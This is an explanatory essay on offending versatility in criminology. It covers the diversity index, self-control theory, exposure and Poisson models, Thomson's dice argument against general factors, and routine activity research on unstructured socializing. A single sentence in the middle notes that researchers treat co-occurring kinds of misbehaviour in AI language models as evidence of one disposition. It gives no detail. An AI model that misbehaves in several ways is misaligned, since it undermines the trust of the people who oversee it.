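# Opportunity, Peers and Situation as Explanations of Offending Versatility

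## What offending versatility is and why it is read as a trait

Offending versatility means committing several different kinds of crime. Someone who steals from shops, gets into fights and sells drugs is versatile, while someone whose record contains only burglaries is specialized. Criminologists have debated for decades which pattern is more common, and the answer bears on what causes crime. If people who steal also tend to assault and defraud, one explanation is that all of these acts stem from a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Another is that these people keep encountering the same opportunities, companions and places, which lead them into different kinds of crime.

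Much law and police practice treats offenders as specialists. Eker and Mus (2016), in their review of theories and empirical studies, *Specialization in offending*, give the example of American sex offender registration laws, which are based on the assumption that people who have committed sexual offences will commit more of them. Similarly, detectives with an unsolved burglary tend to look for suspects among known burglars.

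Researchers have used the word "specialization" in two ways. Older studies measured how often an offender's next crime was of the same type as the last one. Newer studies mostly measure the range of crimes in a record over some period. A person who alternates between theft and assault would not look specialized by the first measure, because they never commit the same type of crime twice in a row, but could by the second, because they commit only two types.

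### The diversity index

The usual measure of range is the diversity index, which criminologists borrowed from ecology. It is the probability that two offences drawn at random from one record are of different kinds, if the first goes back into the pool before the second draw. To calculate it, take each kind of crime's share of the record, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1:

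D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_J²)

Here p₁ is the share of the first kind of crime, and J is the number of kinds the researcher distinguishes. A record of three thefts and one assault has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so D = 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.375. A record with only one kind of crime scores 0. The highest possible score is (J − 1)/J, which is 0.9 with ten kinds and about 0.67 with three, so researchers cannot directly compare scores from studies that use different lists of crimes.

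An offender can have a middling or high score and still clearly prefer one type of crime. In *The Past Is Prologue*, DeLisi, Bunga and colleagues (2019) imagine an offender with 40 arrests for ten types of crime, with 20 of those arrests for the same crime. The range of types suggests versatility, but the repeated arrests for one crime suggest specialization. If the other 20 arrests are spread about evenly over the remaining nine types, the index is roughly 0.72, which is well towards the versatile end.

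Short records also distort the index, by lowering the score. A person with one offence always scores 0. If someone's habits stay fixed and each offence is an independent draw from them, the expected score from N offences is (1 − 1/N) times the score that an endless record would give. A person equally likely to commit any of ten kinds of crime would average 0.45 after two offences, 0.72 after five and 0.81 after ten. Frequent offenders therefore look more versatile partly because they leave more offences to count.

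Most frequent offenders are versatile. *Patterns and correlates of offender versatility and specialization across a 23-year span* used official records and self-reports to trace the offending of 206 at-risk men from late childhood to ages 31–32, and found that versatility was the predominant pattern. Across the group, versatility was consistently associated with frequent offending. The individual-level correlates varied with how versatility was measured, so the evidence for the broad pattern is stronger than the evidence about who is most versatile.

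### Gottfredson and Hirschi's argument

In the best-known interpretation of this pattern, *A General Theory of Crime*, Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argued that criminality is essentially a lack of self-control. Self-control here means the capacity to resist an immediate temptation because of its later consequences. *Self-Control and Offending* (2021), a handbook chapter, still counts their theory among the leading explanations of criminal behaviour.

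The argument starts from crimes rather than criminals. On this account, most crimes are simple and easy, and they bring a small, immediate benefit, such as cash, excitement or the end of a quarrel. The harm to the offender comes later, if it comes at all, and may include arrest, injury, a lost job or the loss of other people's trust. Snatching a purse and starting a fight have little in common in law, but both offer an immediate benefit and may harm the offender later.

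People respond to that bargain differently because those with low self-control do not weigh the long-term consequences as those with high self-control do. Gottfredson and Hirschi hold that people learn self-control early in life and that it is highly resistant to change afterwards. Their argument depends on this strong assumption of stability. Without it, self-control might explain why someone stole on a bad evening at fifteen, but it could not connect that theft with an assault at thirty.

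Versatility follows from these two premises. If crimes of all kinds offer quick gain with delayed drawbacks, and some people keep choosing such gain year after year, then those same people should steal, fight and commit fraud. Gottfredson and Hirschi also expected them to do reckless things that aren't crimes. In a passage that DeLisi and colleagues quote, they wrote that "the evidence of offender versatility is overwhelming".

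Low self-control is one candidate for propensity, the criminologists' term for a person's disposition to commit crime. Other theorists have proposed temperament, psychopathy or differences in neuropsychological functioning, and DeLisi and colleagues point out that all of these predict long and varied criminal records. So do one-factor models of deviance, which trace many kinds of misconduct to a single underlying variable. Versatility alone is therefore not evidence for low self-control over the other traits.

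Eker and Mus report that Gottfredson and Hirschi accepted that one may call some offenders robbers or rapists, but regarded such names as "retrospective rather than predictive". A robbery conviction identifies a person who has robbed, but that person's next offence could be almost anything. Gottfredson and Hirschi added that official records make offenders look more specialized than they are, because officials tend to record only the most serious crime in a series of events.

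The claim about prediction goes too far. DeLisi and colleagues studied serious delinquents in the custody of the California Youth Authority and found that, after controlling for behavioural and demographic differences, an earlier offence made a current offence of the same type more likely for every type they report. An earlier homicide raised the odds of a current one by 1,467 per cent; the increases were 736 per cent for drug sales, 294 for robbery, 200 for aggravated assault and 148 for burglary. These increases are relative, so they are compatible with a great deal of versatility. Even the largest would raise a 1 per cent chance of a particular current offence to only about 14 per cent. Past crimes therefore help somewhat to predict the type of later ones, which a single general trait would not do by itself, but most offenders still have mixed records.

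### Why the argument already needs opportunity

Self-control is a capacity to resist temptations, but it does not determine which temptations arise. In Gottfredson and Hirschi's account, whether a person with low self-control steals, fights or defrauds depends on chance opportunities. An opportunity for a particular crime requires a suitable target with nobody able to protect it. The same person may steal an unattended bag or defraud an employer whose accounts go unchecked, depending on which opportunity arises.

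Later writers made this dependence explicit. According to *Self-control and Criminal Opportunity* (1998), the theory makes the effect of self-control depend on criminal opportunity. The study tested both as predictors of later crime among drug-using offenders, and each had its own effect. It measured how often people committed property crimes and crimes against persons, but not how varied any one person's crimes were. Hay and Forrest (2008), in *Self-Control Theory and the Concept of Opportunity*, likewise argued that the effects of low self-control probably depend on the supply of criminal opportunities.

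Both camps accept that opportunity matters but disagree about how much it explains. Opportunity might only steer people who would offend anyway towards one crime or another, or it might also cause crimes that would otherwise not have happened. POP Center's *Know that opportunity makes the thief*, a guide to problem-oriented policing, says most criminologists take the narrower view, believing that opportunity determines when and where crime occurs while offenders' propensities determine whether it does. The guide itself argues that a society's physical and social arrangements affect the level of crime as much as people's dispositions do, though it acknowledges that this is hard to prove without experiments.

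Three rival explanations of versatility build on the wider view:

- Opportunity: some people's daily lives bring them many chances for many kinds of crime, an idea that routine activity theory develops from the everyday movements of offenders, targets and guardians.
- Peers and accomplices: friends and partners in crime supply the company, the knowledge and the encouragement for offences that a person would not have committed alone.
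- Criminogenic settings: certain combinations of place, people and rules make crime more likely among whoever is present, so people who spend much time in them commit more than one kind.

None of these explanations implies versatility in every case. DeLisi and colleagues observe that theories of context and social learning allow for more specialization than trait theories do, because a particular situation or circle of friends may favour a particular crime. The sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin expected young people to specialize in theft, violence or drug use according to the delinquent subculture around them. Eker and Mus note that other criminologists have argued from the same starting point that contact with offenders teaches a wider range of crimes and so produces versatility. Researchers have to specify which peers and opportunities are involved before they can test a social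 explanation against a trait.

### The amount of crime and the mix of crimes

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two questions as one. The first is about amount, or why some people commit more of every kind of crime than others do. The second is about mix, or why a person's record contains certain crimes in certain proportions, and why those proportions change.

A simple model shows how a trait could drive the amount of crime a person commits without driving the mix. Suppose that a person's rate of committing each kind of crime equals a general propensity multiplied by the number of opportunities for that kind. Doubling the propensity then doubles both thefts and assaults but leaves their shares unchanged, so the mix depends on the balance of opportunities. Three thefts and one assault give a diversity index of 0.375, and so do thirty thefts and ten assaults. Four offences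 of four different kinds give 0.75, which is twice the score of those forty offences. Real life is more complicated, since people with low self-control may also seek out places with many opportunities.

Records of young Canadians show that careers with more incidents are more likely to be versatile. Statistics Canada's *Specialization and versatility in offending* covers 18,753 repeat offenders born in 1987 or 1990. It sorts offences into three broad groups (against the person, against property, and other) and treats a career as specialized if all its offences fall into one group, leaving aside offences against the administration of justice. Among those born in 1987, about half of the careers with two incidents were specialized, compared with a fifth of those with five. More than 90 per cent of careers with 12 or more incidents were versatile. Statistics Canada concludes that the volume of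 offending largely explains who is versatile, and that any personal tendency towards versatility or specialization explains much less.

Chance alone could produce a decline of about that size. If each of a person's offences has a 70 per cent chance of being a property crime and a 15 per cent chance of falling into each of the other two groups, two offences will land in the same group about 54 per cent of the time. Five offences will all do so about 17 per cent of the time, even though the person's habits have not changed. The number of offences also does not identify a cause, because a person may offend often through weak self-control, constant opportunity or both.

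The length of the period studied also matters. A person who only steals cars one year and only sells drugs the next scores 0 in each year, but 0.5 over the two years together if the numbers of offences are equal. Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues, in *Rethinking the “Norm” of Offender Generality*, suspected that some of the versatility found in studies of whole careers arose in this way. Using data on serious felons, they found more specialization over short periods. *Aggregating to Versatility?* (McGloin, Sullivan and Piquero, 2009) examined a proposal that would reconcile the findings. Under this proposal, offenders favour certain crimes for a while, largely because of the opportunities around them, and their preferences add up to a varied career as their situations change. A stable trait does not easily explain such shifts, since it is supposed to be the same before and after.

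In *Local Life Circumstances and Offending Specialization/Versatility*, McGloin, Sullivan and colleagues compared enduring propensity with changing life circumstances and found that both affected versatility in the short term. For example, Eker and Mus describe research on about 4,000 Dutch offenders who committed a narrower range of crimes once they married. But offenders also tend to commit fewer crimes at turning points such as marriage, and a shorter record by itself lowers the diversity index. A drop in the index therefore shows a real change in the mix of crimes only if it remains after correcting for the number of offences.

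Researchers now draw the same inference about AI language models when they take several kinds of misbehaviour occurring together as evidence of one underlying disposition.

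## Why correlated crimes do not reveal their cause

People who steal often can also fight often, even if everyone has the same propensity to offend. This happens if some people spend more time than others in places where both crimes are easy to commit. A calculation with two kinds of crime makes this precise and shows that differences in propensity would produce the same figures.

### Equal propensity, unequal exposure

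In the following model, people have identical propensity and differ only in exposure, the time a person spends in criminogenic settings. Each weekly hour of exposure produces an average of a_j crimes of kind j a year, so person i, who has E_i hours of exposure a week, commits an average of a_j × E_i crimes of kind j a year. The actual number varies by chance around that average, and the model assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that happen independently at a steady rate.

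Among people with equal exposure, only chance makes the counts differ, and the chance behind an extra theft has nothing to do with the chance behind an extra fight. Kuba (2025), in *A Note on Mixed Poisson Distributions*, states the general rule: for a fixed value of the underlying variable, the counts are independent Poisson variables. Their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is therefore zero within such a group. Across people with different exposure, however, the averages a_j × E_i and a_k × E_i rise and fall together because both contain E_i. That gives the covariance for the whole population:

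Cov(crime j, crime k) = a_j × a_k × Var(E)

Var(E) is the variance of exposure, the average squared distance from its mean. So crimes j and k will correlate whenever exposure varies and risky settings produce some of both.

Suppose half of a group spends 2 hours a week in risky settings and the other half spends 18, and each weekly hour produces 0.1 thefts and 0.05 fights a year.

| | Thefts a year | Fights a year |
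|---|---|---|
| Average with 2 hours | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average with 18 hours | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Average for the whole group | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Variance for the whole group | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Mean exposure is 10 hours and everyone is 8 hours above or below it, so Var(E) is 64 and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.05 × 64 = 0.32. The correlation also depends on the variances of the two counts. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) gives the variance of a count in this kind of model as its mean plus the variance of the underlying rates. That is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 for thefts and 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 for fights. The correlation is therefore 0.32 / √(1.64 × 0.66), or about 0.31.

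Now suppose everyone spends the same 10 hours a week in risky settings, but propensity varies. Half of the group offends at 0.2 times the average rate and half at 1.8 times. The first half averages 0.2 thefts and 0.1 fights a year, and the second half averages 1.8 thefts and 0.9 fights. Every figure in the table stays the same, as does anything else a researcher could calculate from the counts. In both versions, two thirds of each person's offences are thefts in the long run, which gives a diversity index of 0.44. The half that offends more will still look more versatile in both, because short records lower the index.

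Longer records would not reveal the cause. Kuba proves that as the scale of such a count grows, the count divided by the scale converges on the underlying variable. So a researcher who watched these people forever would learn each person's rate of offending exactly but still not know whether it came from the person or from the hours.

The size of the correlation is also a poor guide to its cause. If everyone's hours stayed the same for ten years, the ten-year totals would correlate at about 0.81 instead of 0.31, because chance matters less in larger counts. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* reports a similar result from a simulation of a related model. Although the two underlying rates were almost perfectly correlated, the rank correlation between the counts reached only 0.58 when each count averaged 2, and 0.81 when each averaged 10. A weak correlation between two rare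 crimes is therefore poor evidence that they have separate causes.

### How a change of setting changes the mix

So far, all risky settings have offered the same crimes. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of a person's offences in one setting, perhaps a shopping centre, are thefts and 10 per cent are assaults. The diversity index there is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, close to pure specialization. In a second setting, perhaps a street of bars, the shares are reversed and the index is again 0.18. If the person commits the same number of offences in each setting, their overall record is half thefts and half assaults, with an index of 0.50.

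The extra 0.32 comes entirely from the move. When two settings have equal numbers of offences, the combined record's index is the average of the two separate indices plus a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between each crime's share in the two settings. Here the shares differ by 0.8 for each crime, so the move adds (0.64 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.32. Opportunity alone can therefore turn short spells of specialization, like those researchers have found in inmates' records, into a versatile career.

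A person with low self-control who moved between the same two places would have the same record, so the example shows only that a change of setting is enough to vary the mix of offences.

Opportunity can also make crimes correlate negatively. If half the population went only to the shopping centre and half only to the bars, and everyone averaged one offence a year, thefts and assaults would correlate at about −0.24. For opportunity to explain why people who steal also tend to fight, the same settings must offer chances for both crimes, or people who frequent one kind of risky setting must also frequent the other.

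### What one common factor explained

In *The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Osgood, Johnston and colleagues (1988) tested the idea of a single general tendency using three waves of survey self-reports from a nationally representative sample of high school seniors, followed over the four years after high school. The reports covered heavy alcohol use, marijuana use, use of other illicit drugs, dangerous driving and other criminal behaviour. The model separated general involvement in deviance, common to all five behaviours, from influences specific to each.

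General involvement in deviance was relatively stable and accounted for virtually all of the association between different behaviours, but it could not explain why people persisted in a particular one. Someone who used marijuana heavily in the first wave was more likely to do so later than their general level of deviance would predict, and the same held for the other behaviours. To explain that persistence, Osgood and colleagues needed specific influences as important and as stable as the general one. They concluded that theories of a single general tendency account for "some, but far from all" of the meaningful variance.

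The first result fits a trait theory, but the common factor could just as well be a stable difference in how people spend their time. The second result is hard to explain with the simplest version of either theory. If E_i were the only lasting difference between people, nothing specific to marijuana would persist either. An opportunity theory needs separate exposures for separate behaviours, just as a trait theory needs specific tastes or habits alongside the general trait.

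The study also provides less evidence about versatility than its title suggests. It compared how much people engaged in each behaviour but did not measure how varied any one person's crimes were. It grouped all crime apart from drugs and dangerous driving into one category, so the results cannot show whether people who stole also fought. Ullman and Newcomb (1999), in *Transition From Adolescent to Adult*, likewise distinguished general deviance from its components, which were drug use, social conformity and criminal activities. They modelled change in each over 16 years, reasoning that the general and specific parts may change differently.

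A single hidden variable can fit crime data very well. In *A Latent Trait Approach to Unifying Criminal Careers*, Rowe, Osgood and Nicewander (1990) built a model in which one relatively stable propensity, which varies continuously between people, governs both whether they offend and how often. The model fitted data on both in several samples. It also offered an explanation for why the gap between the sexes in taking part in crime differs greatly from one offence to another, as these gaps were consistent with a single difference on the hidden trait.

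The exposure model explains how one difference could have such uneven effects. Suppose that men commit every crime at twice women's rate. For a rare crime, with yearly rates of 0.02 and 0.01, about 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women take part in a given year. For a common crime, with rates of 3 and 1.5, about 95 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women do. The ratio of men's participation to women's falls from 2 to about 1.2, although men's rate is double women's in both cases. But men's rates would also be double if men had the same propensity as women and spent twice as many hours in risky settings. The good fit therefore supports one hidden variable without identifying it, and it concerns the amount of crime, not the mix of offences.

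*Bridging Criminal Careers, Theory, and Policy Through Latent Variable Models* (Osgood and Rowe, 1994) turned this approach into a general framework. Researchers infer a latent variable from its effects instead of observing it directly. Osgood and Rowe distinguish a person's latent tendency to offend from the measured number of offences, and connect the two by a curve and an element of chance. They also specify how the tendency varies between people and how repeated observations of the same person relate to each other.

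The framework's main advantage for studying versatility is that it can include explanatory variables. If the rate of offending is propensity multiplied by exposure, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Researchers who have measured exposure can therefore add it to the model and see how much variation between people remains. This remaining variation is still called a tendency to offend, though it includes the effects of every lasting cause they did not measure.

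### Crimes that lead to other crimes

Crimes can also correlate when people have the same propensity and exposure, because one crime can cause another. A theft can end in a fight over the proceeds, or a drug debt can lead to a burglary. Suppose each person averages one theft a year, 22 per cent of thefts lead to a fight, and each person averages another 0.28 fights a year for other reasons. The averages are 1 theft and 0.5 fights, as in the first example, and the correlation is again about 0.31.

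In this case, the variance of the counts equals their mean, which is a clue to the cause because unequal exposure or unequal propensity would make the variance larger. The clue is lost if each crime also makes another of the same kind more likely, since that increases the variance too. Researchers then need to know the order of events.

*Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* compared explanations of this kind using up to twenty years of data from two national panels. It studied misfortune rather than crime, but the problem has the same structure. A model in which everyone had the same risk fitted badly, one in which some people had a lasting higher risk fitted much better, and one in which each event raised the risk of the next fitted best. Each additional event in a year was associated with an event rate about 17 per cent higher the following year.

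Osgood and colleagues looked for effects of one behaviour on another in their survey and found only one that was significant, from marijuana use to later use of other illicit drugs. This is evidence against one kind of deviance leading to another over years. But the survey had only three waves in four years, so if a theft led to a fight the same night, both would fall within one wave and add to the association that the model attributes to general deviance.

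Intelligence research faces the same problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor of intelligence. But *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes how van der Maas and colleagues showed that abilities that influence one another can produce the same pattern. A general factor emerged from their densely connected network even though the model did not include one.

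### Thomson's dice

Charles Spearman arranged the correlations between mental tests in a table and found that they fell steadily along each row and column, with a nearly constant ratio between any two columns. He called this pattern a hierarchy and held that only a general factor, one common to all the tests, could produce it. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to produce the same pattern without a general factor.

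Thomson scored each of ten imaginary tests by adding up a set of dice. Some dice counted towards more than one test, and the correlation between two tests depended on how many dice they shared. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to one test each. The other 36 were shared, but none counted towards more than five tests, so there was nothing like a general factor.

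Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's formulae to the results. A value of 1 indicated a general factor. The two versions of the test gave averages of 1.04 and 1.01. Thomson also worked out the theoretical correlations for his dice and for a rival set that did contain a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that more than a thousand subjects would be needed to begin telling them apart.

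Different crimes could have overlapping sets of causes. Drinking might contribute to fights, vandalism and dangerous driving, and debt to theft, fraud and drug dealing. An unlit car park beside a bar might contribute to both car theft and fights. With enough causes like these, a statistical analysis of ten crimes could produce a convincing general factor even if no single cause affected more than five of them.

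Thomson himself pointed out that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately and that a random arrangement might not produce the same result. He also warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction, since the correlations did not settle whether it existed.

He later argued that mental tests draw on a large stock of small elements, which he called bonds. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the modern form of this theory, in which any two tests correlate because they share some basic processes. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that if any bond can contribute to any test, the stock of bonds is just general ability divided into parts. The objection has force against the later theory but not against his 1916 dice example, in which no element contributed to more than half of the tests. A criminologist who appeals to overlapping causes should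 therefore name causes that affect some crimes and not others, because a list of influences that each promote every crime would amount to a general factor.

### Measuring opportunity without looking at the crimes

One objection to situational explanations is that they can fit any pattern of offending, so no pattern tests them. If thefts and fights correlate, a proponent can say that the thieves and fighters shared risky settings. If they do not correlate, the proponent can say that the settings differed, and if someone's record changes, that their opportunities changed.

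The objection holds when researchers infer opportunity from the crimes themselves, but not when they measure it independently, for example from diaries of where people spent their time or surveys of how many unguarded targets a neighbourhood contains. The same applies to traits. A psychologist who infers low self-control from a long criminal record cannot then use low self-control to explain that record.

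Insurers handle a similar problem when they adjust premiums to past claims. *Bivariate phase-type distributions for experience rating in disability insurance* (2024) models the expected number of claims as a hidden personal factor multiplied by a known term. Because the known term does not come from the claims, the claims can be used to estimate the hidden factor.

Independent measurements could show that the exposure model is wrong. If the model is right, thefts and fights should correlate at 0.31 in the whole group, but not among people who all spend 2 hours a week in risky settings, or among those who all spend 18. If the correlation remains within each subgroup, something other than time in risky settings is linking the two crimes.

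Careless measurement can mislead in either direction. Suppose exposure is the only cause, but the survey puts one person in five into the wrong group. Thefts and fights will then correlate at about 0.35 among those recorded at 2 hours and 0.16 among those recorded at 18. A researcher might attribute these remaining correlations to propensity, when they come entirely from errors in recording exposure.

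Selection, the process by which people with certain dispositions end up in certain settings or friendships, can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose that hours in risky settings have no effect on crime, and that half of the group has a high propensity and half a low one. If the high-propensity half also enjoys such places and spends 18 hours a week there, while the other half spends 2, the correlation between thefts and fights will vanish within each half, as the exposure model predicts. But closing the settings would prevent no crime, because the hours spent there have no effect on it.

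Researchers can adjust for measured self-control, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the measure. If years in risky settings weaken people's self-control, the adjustment also removes part of those settings' effect on offending.

### Observations that separate the accounts

Better evidence comes from changes, and from effects that one account predicts and the other does not. To bear on versatility, a study also has to count different kinds of crime separately, because total offending cannot show that a setting links theft with violence. Four kinds of observation are especially useful:

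- Change within a person. A stable trait cannot explain why the same person steals and fights more in months with more exposure. In the worked example, going from 2 to 18 hours raises expected thefts from 0.2 to 1.8 a year and fights from 0.1 to 0.9. Comparing people with themselves removes every difference between them that stays constant. It does not remove passing causes, such as a family quarrel that drives someone both onto the street and into a fight.
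- Outside changes in settings. When a bar closes or a school alters its hours, people's exposure changes for reasons unrelated to their dispositions. If several kinds of crime then fall together, shared exposure was one of their causes. If propensity multiplies exposure, the fall should be largest among people with high propensity, so a change of this kind can reveal both causes at work.
- Effects specific to one crime. A general change in self-control should affect all crimes that depend on it, while a better car lock should mainly affect car theft. What blocked offenders do next matters as well. If they turn to burglary and total crime stays the same, opportunity has only steered them; if the total falls, it was also causing crime.
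- Associations that survive a correction for selection. Random assignment to settings is the most reliable correction, because it makes people's dispositions similar on average across settings. Where that is impossible, researchers can measure propensity before people enter a setting and compare those who were alike at the start. Such comparisons still leave room for differences that nobody measured.

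## Routine activities and the supply of opportunities

Routine activity theory explains crime by the everyday movements that bring offenders and targets together. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States rose between 1947 and 1974, while the country was growing richer. Anyone who traced crime mainly to poverty would have expected it to fall. Cohen and Felson focused on how people spent their days and said little about offenders' characteristics.

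### How a richer society can have more crime

Their theory covers predatory crime, in which an offender harms someone or takes their property. Such a crime requires three things to come together in the same place at the same time:

- A motivated offender, meaning someone willing and able to commit the crime. Cohen and Felson left the source of the motivation to other theories.
- A suitable target, which may be a person or an object. Objects are more suitable when they are valuable, easy to move, visible and within reach.
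- The absence of a capable guardian. Guardians are rarely police officers. A neighbour, or anyone who happens to be at home, can be enough to put off a burglar.

Because all three have to coincide, crime can rise while the number of motivated offenders stays the same. Suppose a burglar walks past ten houses a day. If two in ten are empty and five in ten contain something worth stealing, he passes one good target a day on average. If five in ten are empty and eight in ten contain something worth stealing, he passes four, although he is no more inclined to burgle than before.

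Post-war prosperity increased the opportunities for crime in American life. More women took jobs and more young people went to college, which left more homes empty during the day. Cars allowed offenders to travel further and were worth stealing. Osgood, Wilson and colleagues (1996) recount in *Routine Activities and Individual Deviant Behavior* that Felson later attacked what he named the "pestilence fallacy", the assumption that crime must come from other bad things.

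Routine activity theory explains changes in the amount of crime in a country. It does not yet explain versatility, because empty houses create opportunities for burglary and parked cars create opportunities for car theft, but different people may commit each crime. To explain why one person commits both, the theory needs a version that applies to individuals.

### From crime rates to individuals

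Osgood and colleagues changed each of the three elements of routine activity theory. They dropped the motivated offender and assumed that the motivation lies in the situation, an idea they took from the sociologists Scott Briar and Irving Piliavin. They give the example of an informal basketball game, where one player comes to the court looking for a game and another joins only because a friend calls out as he passes. In their view, most deviance starts in the second way.

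They replaced the suitable target with any situation in which a deviant act is possible and rewarding. This let them include drug use and reckless driving, which often have no victim in the usual sense. They replaced the guardian with the authority figure, someone whose role includes a duty to respond to misbehaviour, such as a parent, a coach or a shop assistant. The definition depends on this duty rather than on affection, so a teenager who dislikes his father will still find it easier to smoke marijuana when his father is out.

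Unstructured socializing, which is time spent with friends without an authority figure or organized activity, brings these conditions together. Friends make deviance easier because they may supply drugs, keep watch during a theft or help in a fight. They also make it more rewarding by providing an audience for anyone seeking a reputation for daring. Intervention is less likely when no authority figure is present, and the lack of an organized activity leaves time for deviance.

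The conditions of unstructured socializing aren't specific to theft, violence or drugs, so an evening spent this way could encourage all three. Unstructured socializing may therefore be the shared exposure that produces versatility without a shared trait. But Osgood and colleagues also recognized conditions that apply only to particular acts. Shoplifting requires a shop, and embezzlement requires a position of financial trust. Different crimes should rise and fall together because of the general conditions but diverge because of the specific ones.

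Osgood and colleagues assumed that people vary widely and continuously in their susceptibility to temptation, and that most would give in occasionally. They claimed only that, other things being equal, people who spend more time in tempting situations will misbehave more often. The later Situational Action Theory goes further by making the interaction between person and setting its central claim.

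### The same people between 18 and 26

To test their version, Osgood and colleagues used Monitoring the Future, a national survey of American high school seniors. They followed members of the classes of 1977 to 1981 through five questionnaires between the ages of 18 and 26. Between 1,782 and 1,840 people gave enough answers, depending on the behaviour. The survey excludes people who left school early, roughly a fifth of each age group.

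Respondents reported how often they did 13 everyday activities. Four of these usually involve unstructured socializing: riding around in a car for fun, meeting friends informally, going to parties and going out in the evening. The researchers left out visits to bars because they are too closely tied to drinking, and time at work, school or church because it may reflect a commitment to conventional life. The outcomes were the five behaviours that the 1988 study of general deviance had linked through one common factor: crime, heavy drinking, marijuana use, other illicit drug use and dangerous driving.

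The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which compares people only with themselves. They subtracted each person's average from that person's answers. Someone who scored 4, 3 and 2 for evenings out in successive waves enters the analysis as +1, 0 and −1, while someone who scored 5 every time contributes nothing. Subtracting the averages also removes the effect of stable self-control, whether or not the survey measured it.

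People misbehaved more at times when they did more unstructured socializing. Of the 20 associations between the four activities and the five behaviours, 19 were positive and 16 were statistically significant. A one-step increase in how often people went to parties, such as from once or twice a month to at least once a week, was associated with a rise of 0.33 on the 0-to-5 scale for heavy drinking.

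Free time and company were not enough by themselves to increase deviance. Dates and trips to the cinema also take people out of the house with others, but they showed almost no sign of increasing deviance once the analysis controlled for the other activities. People who spent more time relaxing alone did drink and use drugs somewhat more, which an explanation based on friends would not predict, but the link was weak. None of the associations for the nine other activities remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, compared with 11 of the 20 for unstructured socializing.

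The size of the effect varied greatly from one behaviour to another:

| Behaviour | Variation within people that the four unstructured activities alone explained | Part of the age trend that all 13 activities explained | Part of the gap between the sexes that all 13 activities explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1.9% | 27% | 16% |
| Heavy drinking | 10.1% | 44% | 45% |
| Marijuana use | 4.6% | 48% | 99% |
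| Other illicit drug use | 1.8% | None (the trend grew) | All (the gap reversed) |
| Dangerous driving | 0.6% | 40% | 17% |

The figures in the first column limit how much correlation these activities could create between the behaviours. A shared cause cannot create a correlation larger than the square root of the product of the shares of variance it explains in the two behaviours. That limit is √(0.101 × 0.046), or about 0.07, for heavy drinking and marijuana use, and about 0.04 for crime and heavy drinking. These limits apply only to changes within people, after adjusting for age and the other nine activities. Even so, they leave a great deal of room for other links between the behaviours.

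Better measurement would probably raise the limit, since five or six answer categories describe a social life only roughly. Osgood and colleagues fitted a second model that corrected for errors in the activity measures and again found strong relationships with all five behaviours. In that model, routine activities explained 88 per cent of the age trend in crime instead of 27 per cent. They explained too much of the trend in the other four behaviours, where accounting for them reversed its direction. The method therefore heavily affects the estimated size of the effect but not its direction.

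Fixed effects also limit what can be learned about versatility, because they remove stable habits along with stable traits. If a person goes out five nights a week for eight years, comparing that person with themselves over time cannot detect the effect of this consistently high exposure. The common factor in the 1988 study was fairly stable, so most of what it represents lies outside this test. Exposure is still related to several behaviours once stable traits are removed, but the test does not measure what share of the lasting differences between people comes from exposure.

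Differences between respondents gave some further support to the opportunity account. Those with highly educated parents drank heavily, used drugs and drove dangerously more often than others, which does not fit easily with the idea that deviance reflects disadvantage. They also went to more parties and spent more evenings out, and the 13 activities accounted for 87 per cent of the link between parents' education and heavy drinking. Osgood and colleagues suggest that better-off parents give their children more freedom of movement and more time for friends.

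The study measured the amount of each behaviour, not the variety of anyone's crimes. Its crime scale adds up scores from 0 to 4 for each of ten offences, three violent and seven against property. A person could score 8 by committing two kinds of offence many times or eight kinds rarely. The same change in routine was associated with higher levels of several behaviours, but the results do not show whether a person who started going out more began to fight as well as steal.

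Osgood and colleagues also considered whether people went out because they already intended to misbehave. They thought this implausible for most pairs of activities and behaviours, since few people go to a party to steal, but they conceded that someone might go to one to smoke marijuana. They also could not rule out that some other change, such as a new circle of friends, led to both more evenings out and more crime.

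### What happens while friends hang out

Hanging out could be associated with crime for several reasons, only some of which concern opportunity. In *Why is involvement in unstructured socializing related to adolescent delinquency?*, Hoeben and Weerman (2016) tested four possible processes among 610 people aged 11 to 20. Time with friends might give young people more opportunities for delinquency, expose them to group pressure, make them more tolerant of delinquency or bring them into contact with delinquent peers.

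Their measure of exposure was better than asking how often someone goes out. In two waves of interviews, they used time diaries to find out where the young people had been and what they were doing there, so they could identify hours that met the definition of unstructured socializing. Separate surveys covered the four processes and delinquency. Like Osgood and colleagues, they analysed changes within individuals.

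Three of the four processes helped to explain the relationship, but at most one of those three is opportunity in the strict sense, so a purely situational account is incomplete. A teenager who becomes more tolerant of theft during an evening out keeps that attitude after the evening's opportunities have passed. If enough evenings have this effect, the setting will have produced a disposition, and researchers might later attribute the crime to that disposition rather than to the setting that produced it.

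Hoeben and Weerman measured how often their respondents offended, both overall and separately for violence, theft and vandalism. Separate measures can show whether socializing is related to each kind of crime, but they do not show how varied one person's offences are. Measuring that would require combining that person's counts into something like the diversity index.

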